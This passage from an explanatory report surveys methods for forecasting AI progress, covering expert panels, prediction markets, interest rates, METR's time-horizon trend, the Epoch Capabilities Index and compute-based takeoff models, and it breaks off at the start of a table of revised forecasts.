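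Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's forecasts hardly changed. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one.

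Two separate surveys could have shown the rise but not which people moved the other way. However, it is hard to keep the same people in a panel. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves. The 264 are about two-thirds of the experts and superforecasters who answered at least one of the first three waves. Those who stayed may follow AI more closely than those who left, so their change of mind may not be typical of the original panel.

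### Forecasts of AI's effects

In more recent waves, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked what the world would look like if AI progress by 2030 turned out slow or rapid. Readers who reject the 23% can still use these conditional forecasts by combining them with their own probability for each scenario. The cybercrime figures below come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which also has conditional forecasts of catastrophes. The health figures come from Wave 10, in June and July 2026, published in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

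| Median expert forecast | Recent figure | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $21 billion | $46 billion | $70 billion |

If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. Emerging economies would grow by close to 6%, about as fast as in the 2000s. Some panellists feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries. Forecasters expected average life satisfaction, now 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, to hardly change in any scenario, and pointed out that it had hardly changed even during the pandemic.

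The gap between the slow and rapid columns isn't a pure estimate of the effect of faster AI. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, and slow progress could speed up in the 2030s, so the gap in 2050 may reflect a head start of only a few years. A world with rapid AI progress would probably also have had more investment and fewer wars or recessions, which would affect health and growth directly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the world's data centres of the largest type to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. In the same wave, the median expert predicted a programming score for the end of 2030 that an OpenAI model reached soon after the survey closed.

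### Prediction platforms

Prediction platforms also collect forecasts repeatedly, but from anyone who wants to take part. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities and compete for points. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, they trade contracts that pay a set amount, such as $1, if an event happens. If a contract costs 30 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 40% chance expects to make 10 cents by buying it. Purchases like this push the price up, so people read the price as the market's probability.

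A series of contracts with different deadlines gives a probability distribution over arrival dates. Suppose contracts on the invoice system from the first section cost 12 cents for arrival by the end of 2027, 30 cents for 2028 and 52 cents for 2030. These prices imply an 18% chance that the system arrives during 2028 and a median arrival date shortly before the end of 2030.

Market prices are less reliable as probabilities when the event is distant. If money earns 4% a year elsewhere, even someone certain that an event will happen by 2040 would pay only about 58 cents today for $1 in 14 years. A trader who thinks an event is impossible has little reason to correct a price of 5 cents, because betting against it ties up 95 cents for 14 years to earn 5. Long-dated prices can therefore be too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones, unless the platform pays interest on the money.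 Some traders will also pay more than a contract is worth because it insures them against a loss. A clerk, for example, might buy contracts that pay out if AI can do clerical work. Nobody will pay much for a contract on a catastrophe that would leave no one alive to collect the money.

The exact wording of a question matters as much on forecasting platforms as it does in surveys. One long-running Metaculus question on general AI requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a model car from instructions, among other things. A system could meet all the requirements and still do poorly at an ordinary job such as accounts clerk. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander complains that platforms cover few questions and that users exploit the details of the resolution criteria. But a precise question can help check looser ones. In late 2025, Bouchard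 noted that Metaculus users expected a reliable general household robot in mid-2032, well after the 2030 date in LEAP's scenarios, though the Metaculus question had stricter conditions than the slow scenario.

Many of the forecasters on these platforms are now AI systems. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament on 20 August 2026. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander describes a conversation in which the founder of a forecasting start-up said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. AI forecasters should make prices more accurate on ordinary questions about politics and business. It is less clear that they help with questions about AGI, because their successes have been on questions that resolve soon. Agents built on the same few models may also make the same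 mistakes, so a hundred of them could add much less information than a hundred people.

AI also makes it easier to repeat forecasts often. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard, launched by the institute in September 2026, on which several language models forecast catastrophic risks in close to real time. But when a developer replaces one of these models with a newer one, the panel's membership in effect changes, and a change in the forecast may come from the new model rather than from news about the world.

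### Interest rates and share prices

Investors bet far more money on the future through bonds and shares than through prediction markets. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used long-term interest rates to argue that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, whether it went well or badly.

Their argument starts from why people save. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today and may prefer to borrow. Someone who expects humanity to be extinct in ten years has no reason to save either. In both cases lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. In the standard model, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is roughly

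*r* = *ρ* + *θ* × *g* + *m*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of their consumption, *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as they get richer, and *m* is the yearly chance of extinction. If *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 1, *g* is 2% and *m* is zero, the interest rate is 3%. If people are certain that growth will be 20%, the rate is about 21%. An extinction risk of 1% a year adds about one percentage point.

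Investors who merely think such growth is possible have a much smaller effect. Suppose there is some chance that AI raises growth from 2% to 20% ten years from now and keeps it there for the following twenty. With the same *ρ* and *θ* and no extinction risk, the model gives these yearly rates on a 30-year bond:

| Chance of the AI boom | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate | 3.0% | 3.4% | 5.3% | 14.8% |

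A 50% chance of an AI boom raises the long-term interest rate by only 2.3 percentage points, while certainty would raise it by almost 12. In a boom, people would end up about 47 times richer and would hardly need a bond's payout. They buy the bond mainly in case the boom doesn't come, so that case largely sets its price. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't sure of an AI boom, but weak evidence on whether they give it a 10% chance.

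Other forces can easily hide an effect of 0.4 points. Central banks, government borrowing and ageing populations all move real rates. Companies that borrow to build data centres push rates up even if lenders expect nothing unusual from AI. The model also assumes that savers share in the growth. Workers who expect AI to enrich shareholders and eliminate their own jobs have a reason to save more, which pushes rates down. Investors may also be wrong about AI, and anyone who spots the mistake might wait years for prices to adjust.

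Share prices are even harder to interpret. A company worth $1 trillion could have a 50% chance of becoming a $2 trillion business or a 10% chance of becoming a $10 trillion one. Its value also depends on whether competitors force it to pass the gains on to customers, so very capable AI could produce only modest profits.

The interest-rate argument is much stronger against forecasts of explosive growth than against forecasts of capable AI. LEAP's median expert expects growth of only 5% in advanced economies in 2050 even if AI progresses rapidly, which in the simple model above would mean a real rate of about 6% then. A bond trader could believe that AI will be able to do every clerk's job by 2035, expect firms to take another twenty years to reorganise around it, and still lend at ordinary rates.

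## Extrapolating measured performance

Forecasters can test AI models on fixed tasks, plot the results against the models' release dates and extend the line. This doesn't work for long with an ordinary benchmark, because within a few years the best models score close to 100% and scores can't rise much further. METR's time horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, which has no maximum, so the line can continue for as long as METR can find harder tasks.

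### From timed tasks to a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled about 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Converting a data file by working out the rules from examples takes about an hour, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours.

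To find these lengths, METR timed skilled people, most of them contractors with about five years' experience, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. METR's staff estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no usable timing.

METR then ran each AI agent, a model with tools for running code, about eight times on every task and marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. Agents pass less often on tasks that take people longer. Kwa and colleagues described this with a logistic curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

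*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

The curve has two adjustable numbers for each model. When *t* equals *h* the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values that make the observed passes and fails most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that 16 crossword tasks don't count 16 times. Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

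*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, so its *β* is about 1. With that *β*, its predicted chance of completing a four-hour task is 20%.

A two-hour time horizon means that an AI system succeeds about 50% of the time on tasks that take humans two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than humans, so the horizon is not the length of time a system can work alone, though people often read it that way. The 50% is an average, and the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes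 to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* × (release date).

A rise of 1 in log₂ *h* is one doubling, so the doubling time is 1/*b*. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, or seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The line ran from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of about two seconds, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 80% horizon was roughly five times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, includes newer models and reports a doubling time of 207 days.

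Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the line more than any single point on it. If METR chose tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the line would rise just as fast. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, AI would reach any given level only 3.3 doublings later than the line predicts, or about 23 months at the original rate.

Changing the tasks can still change the slope. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR released in January 2026, expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Although the AI models were almost the same, the estimated doubling time among those released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, making recent progress look about a quarter faster. The line became steeper because the new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of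 GPT-5 by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old figures for the earliest models.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and METR measured its horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes on the new tasks. The end of 2026 is 402 days after the release, so a doubling time of *d* days gives a forecast of 5.33 × 2^(402/*d*) hours.

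| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 212 days | 20 hours |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 29 hours |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 45 hours |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 122 hours |

The starting point is as uncertain as the growth rate. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. Even if the time horizon doubles exactly every 131 days, that range becomes 24 to 102 hours after about 13 months.

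The first result of 2026 was above both the 20-hour and the 45-hour path. For early February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the 212-day rate gives about 7 hours and the 131-day rate about 8. METR measured 12 hours, but its interval was wide enough to include both estimates.

By 20 November, when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update, the forecasts had risen to 17 hours at the 212-day rate, 36 at the 131-day rate and nearly 90 at the 89-day rate. Faisal reported a working week, about 40 hours, for leading models, which is much closer to the 131-day forecast than to the others. As with Cotra's forecast, the update's new tasks make the comparison rough, but the original 212-day rate now looks too slow for software tasks.

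### Too few long tasks

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the length of the rest. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) excludes every task whose length METR only estimated, which leaves 96 of the 162 longer tasks.

In March 2026, METR (2026) compared its staff's estimates of task length with the time people later took to complete the tasks. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the actual time, so a task recorded as 16 hours could easily take four hours. Because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, METR thinks most of its longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded. A rough correction would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, from 12 hours to between seven and nine, but METR couldn't rule out a much smaller or larger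 cut.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be biased if stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks, because METR's times for those tasks would then be too short. An error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend, unlike one that is the same at every length. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check for this bias, and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has raised a similar concern about the long tasks that nobody timed.

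Wide intervals also make the measure a poor guide to progress over short periods. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that METR's intervals for GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlap substantially, although the newer model was obviously better. METR (2026) mostly agrees, saying in a January note on the method's limitations that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. But it defended the long-run slope, because horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude and errors of a factor of two matter little over that range.

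METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter, describes the expanded task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models pass almost every task. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model rarely fails, METR has few failures to use in estimating the task length at which it would fail half the time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's rule of leaving models above 16 hours out of the trend. Leaving them out avoids unreliable measurements, but then the trend can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down with the newest models.

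METR has since written longer tasks, but Cotra doubts that the measure will remain meaningful. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a team can usually split a month-long software project into pieces. If AI systems could reliably do the 80-hour pieces and coordinate with one another, they might manage projects of almost any size. Cotra expects this to work only partly, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

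### The choice of tasks and of curve

There are so few long tasks that a handful of them can change the result. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

A company can raise its models' horizon without seeing the tasks, though. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of the original tasks were in the range of lengths where models made most of their progress in 2025. Most were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which AI companies train for anyway. Passing one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. METR accepted much of this in its January note. Companies can train models on any task that a computer can mark, so it is hard to write such tasks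 without overestimating how well models do in real work.

The logistic curve also causes problems because it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, whereas models occasionally fail at easy things. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon. METR tested this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

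*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) estimated from METR's original figures that models would need 14 months, or two doublings of their time horizon, to complete at 80% reliability the tasks they could then complete at 50%. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about ten times its 80% horizon, a gap that would take more than three doublings to close. Some of the increase probably comes from the curve METR fitted, since the alternatives it tried for recent models mostly lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% one.

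Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data to estimate the shape of the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes, so some of the fast early growth may come from models passing through this range. This can't explain the rapid growth of 2026, when the leading models were already far beyond 30 minutes.

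### Passing a test and doing the work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic marking, and most work has neither. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or having to coordinate with others as events unfold. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by roughly 8%.

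However, AI improved just as fast on the messier tasks as on the others. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points between early 2023 and 2025. If the same is true of real work, AI's ability to do messy work lags the trend by a fixed number of doublings but grows at the same rate.

METR's experiment with its own code suggests how large such a delay could be. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained the code, and AI agents performed about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times. An eight-hour horizon therefore means eight hours of work for a new contractor, which an experienced employee might finish in 30 to 90 minutes. METR also found that human maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench, a common programming benchmark.

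Outside software, the delay can be much longer. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. At 131 days per doubling, those tasks would be about two years behind software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

Naam disputes that the delay is fixed. OpenAI's figures for its own research work, at 80% success, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, the trend gives the wrong growth rate for real work as well as the wrong level. The evidence is thin because it covers only four months at one company, but it comes from actual research projects, while METR's evidence for equal rates comes from tasks with at most half of the messy features.

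Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that people risk reading too much into even the 80% figures because the tasks are so unrealistic. METR itself warns that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over, and that some work is worth automating only at a success rate above 98%. METR can't measure horizons at 99%, which would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths and almost no grading errors. An accounts department that can tolerate only one wrong payment in a hundred therefore can't use METR's chart to predict when AI will be reliable enough for it.

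### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Timing people is slow and expensive, so Epoch AI's index does without it. Ho and colleagues described the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* in December 2025. Any one benchmark is informative only for a while, since early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. But many models have taken several benchmarks, and these overlaps allow Epoch to place all of them on one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

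1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all the *C*s, *D*s and *α*s together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores.

Suppose there are three models and two benchmarks. To keep the arithmetic simple, *α* is 1 for both benchmarks and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

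| | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark | Capability (*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New model | not tested | 88% | 5 |

The middle model's 88% on the easy benchmark gives it a capability of 2. Its 27% on the hard benchmark gives that benchmark a difficulty of 3, so the new model's 88% there gives it a capability of 5. The old and new models are therefore five points apart on the index, even though they never took the same test. The new model would score 99% on the easy benchmark, only 11 percentage points above the middle model, which would make its progress easy to miss.

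The index can use any published benchmark and keeps working when one of them saturates. But its units have no meaning outside the index. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. As Nguyen and Fithian note, Epoch gives up METR's link to human time to combine many benchmarks. With METR's measure, an economist can at least ask how many clerks' tasks take less than eight hours, but can't look up what five index points would mean for a clerk. A single number also hides uneven progress, since a model that improves only at mathematics can gain as much as one that improves a little at everything.

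Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do. We can tell that one model is better than another, but not by how much, so we can't tell from the data whether progress is speeding up. In the example above, the three capabilities are 0, 2 and 5, but an equally valid scale could use e^*C*, which gives 1, 7 and 148. Steady progress of two points a year on the index would be exponential growth on the other scale. Time horizons grow exponentially in hours, which are at least a unit that employers use, but Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that hours are not equal steps in difficulty either.

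A change of pace on the same scale is still informative. METR used a version of this index to find that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A forecaster who treats a one-time jump as part of the slope will overestimate next year's progress.

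Some forecasters convert index scores into METR hours to estimate time horizons that METR hasn't measured. Naam's benchmark figures came from such a conversion, so any error in it also affects the gaps Naam found between benchmarks and real work.

### Exponential or faster

Exponential growth means that every doubling takes equally long. Growth is faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes *d* days and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time before it, then *n* doublings take

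*d* × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*) days.

The total never exceeds *d*/(1 − *r*), however large *n* becomes. If *d* is 131 days and *r* is 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 1,310 days, which would be in June 2029 if counted from Opus 4.5. An infinite horizon would mean that AI succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. METR thinks there is a good argument that AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite horizon.

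| Starting from Opus 4.5 | Horizon on 20 November 2026 | Reaches a working month (167 hours) | Reaches a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 212 days | 17 hours | October 2028 | November 2030 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 36 hours | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 131 days, then 10% less each time | 44 hours | May 2027 | January 2028 |

METR fitted several curves to data on models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. METR also rejected curves that level off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. In later data, the doubling time appears to be getting shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months,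 or about 110 days.

Doubling times may not keep falling. The fall so far could reflect a single switch to a faster exponential in 2024, when companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the ones it gets right. Newsroom America credits this method with much of the gain in programming and mathematics. Companies can quickly raise the share of computing power they devote to it only while that share is small, so progress could even slow down again, though it hadn't by November 2026.

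A different argument for faster growth starts from the slope *β* of each model's success curve, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model passes 98% of one-minute tasks, its 50% horizon is 49 minutes with a *β* of 1, 40 hours with a *β* of 0.5, and about 48 working years with a *β* of 0.25. So if *β* keeps falling in newer models, horizons could explode without any improvement on short tasks. In a discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a supporter of the argument admits that the trend in slopes is noisy, and that across all companies it became statistically significant only with Opus 4.5. METR's method also estimates slopes poorly, because a few failures on easy tasks are enough to flatten the curve.

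The choice of curve greatly affects the forecasts of AI progress models that use time horizons as an input. According to METR, changing how much harder or easier each doubling gets in the AI Futures Model can move the predicted arrival of the first AI system able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

Current measurements can't show whether growth is steady or accelerating. In November 2026 the steady 131-day curve and the accelerating one differ by about a quarter, far less than the error on any recent horizon. A year later the steady curve gives a horizon of about 250 hours and the accelerating one nearly 1,100. METR could tell those apart if it can find tasks that long and people willing to be timed on them for months.

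## Models built from compute, algorithms and AI-assisted research

Extending a trend doesn't explain it, so some forecasters model the causes of progress instead. AI improves because companies use more computing power, researchers find better algorithms and, increasingly, AI systems do some of the research. A forecaster who understood these causes well could predict a change of pace before it appeared in test results.

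### Effective compute

A company can build a better model by using more compute to train it, or by finding algorithms that get more out of the same compute. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10 units of compute, and a year later its researchers can train an equally good one with 2 units, so their algorithms have become five times as efficient. If the laboratory also has 2.6 times as much compute by then, its next model has 5 × 2.6, or 13, times the effective compute of the first. An estimate like this needs both numbers because, as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out, gains from hardware and algorithms multiply and neither is negligible for long.

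The figures of 5 and 2.6, for yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency and compute, are the starting values in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). They multiply to give total growth of 13 times a year, so their logarithms add. The logarithm of 5 is 63% of the logarithm of 13, so algorithms account for 63% of the growth in this example. The table keeps compute growth at 2.6 times a year and varies efficiency growth.

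| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Doubling time | Share due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.8 times | 4.0 months | 53% |
| 5 times | 13 times | 3.2 months | 63% |
| 6 times | 15.6 times | 3.0 months | 65% |

The threefold figure is a 2024 estimate that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still used. The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Researchers get such estimates by comparing how much training compute older and newer models needed to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues measured capability with the index described in the previous section. The estimate depends on the measure, because a method that makes models much better at mathematics but no better at writing raises efficiency on a mathematics test but not on a writing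 test.

Outsiders also have to guess how much compute companies use. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says guesses about Anthropic have typically been too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best available. If outsiders overestimate compute more for new models than for old ones, they underestimate how much algorithms have improved. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test their ideas, so a shortage could slow algorithmic progress too.

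### Biological anchors and Davidson's takeoff model

To turn effective compute into a date, a forecaster has to decide how much compute is enough. Early forecasters based their estimates on the human brain. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the number of operations the brain performs each second to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In her 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to *train* something like a brain, and allowed for algorithms improving over time. Her median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

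If effective compute grows fast, a large error in the estimated requirement can shift such a forecast by only a few years. Suppose the requirement is 10,000 times today's effective compute. At 13-fold growth a year, companies would reach it in 3.6 years. If the true requirement is 1,000 times higher, they would need another 2.7 years. At threefold growth a year, the same error would add 6.3 years.

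Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept the brain-based requirement but let AI help with research before it could do everything. Davidson divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute would be needed to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Each automated task speeds up research, which brings the next one sooner. (GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, works in a similar way.) With Davidson's settings, the model gave 2040 for human-level AI. The AI Futures Project says compute and algorithms have since advanced faster than he expected, and that updated figures give the late 2020s or early 2030s.

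### The AI Futures Model, step by step

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, based its model on evidence about AI itself instead of comparisons with the brain. The model has two main milestones. The first is an Automated Coder, which can do all of an AI company's programming, so the company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the company's best researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, so the company no longer needs human researchers. The definitions allow the coder to use up to 5% of the company's compute and the researcher up to 1%.

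A simulation repeats the following steps:

1. The forecaster supplies the expected growth in the leading company's staff and compute.
2. The model adds the work of AI coders to that of human ones.
3. Coding labour and the compute available for experiments determine how many experiments the company can run.
4. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment.
5. These discoveries make the algorithms more efficient, although each further gain takes more research than the last.
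6. Multiplying the new efficiency by training compute gives the new effective compute. More of it makes AI better at coding and research taste, and the calculation returns to step 2.

The effective compute needed for an Automated Coder is estimated with one of three methods, explained below. The amount needed for a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows. The AI Futures Project estimated this rate of improvement from how fast AI passed through the range of human ability on other measures. The project runs many simulations with different values to get a probability distribution.

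METR's simpler model shows the loop in two formulas. Let *E* be effective compute, and *H* the level of *E* at which AI can do half of AI research. The share that AI can do is

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*H*/*E*)^*v*),

where *v* sets how quickly automation spreads as AI improves. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, *S*, is proportional to

(*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(−*β*),

where *L* is human labour and *C* is compute. If AI can do 90% of the work, people can concentrate on the remaining 10%, which is like having ten times as many of them. But *α* is only about 0.2 in the middle of METR's range, so ten times the labour speeds up research by about 1.6 times. The last term makes progress harder as the easy ideas run out. If *β* is 0.5, algorithms that are already 100 times more efficient need ten times as much research effort to keep improving at the same rate.

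Once AI does all the research, progress keeps accelerating without more compute only if AI's research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With Lifland's median values in December 2025, each doubling of research speed from better taste alone took 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings took less and less time.

### Three ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder

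The original model used METR's time horizon. The forecaster chose the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model found the effective compute at which the trend would reach it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, first chose three working years at 80% success. In April 2026 he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change makes the forecast date only about six months earlier. But Kokotajlo had also wondered whether one month would be enough or 100 years would be necessary, and at the same doubling rate those two horizons give dates more than three years apart.

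In August the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer this method because they have a better idea of what speed-up an Automated Coder implies. A speed-up of 1 means AI doesn't help, so they assume the speed-up *minus one* doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median values were a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder.

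| | Aug 2026 | Jan 2027 | Jun 2027 | Nov 2027 | Apr 2028 | Sep 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 33 |
| Speed-up minus one | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

To reach 20, the speed-up minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which is log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that takes 21 months and gives May 2028. Changing one value at a time moves the date by up to a year:

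| Changed value | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Speed-up is now 1.2, the top of the range from a METR trial | May 2029 |
| Speed-up is now 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months, a corrected figure from staff surveys | November 2027 |
| Required speed-up is 32, the median in the full model | September 2028 |

The third method uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. If that company earns $50 billion a year and the forecaster thinks a company with an Automated Coder would earn $500 billion, the method implies that AI must gain another 15 points. At the pace Lifland and colleagues assumed in August, that would take about a year. Revenue is easier to check than a speed-up, but it also depends on prices and on how much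 compute a company reserves for customers, and a company could keep an Automated Coder for its own staff.

Kokotajlo got almost the same date from all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the values for each method. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing values, but acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured ones that confirmed its views.

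### Revisions up to August 2026

| Median date for an Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
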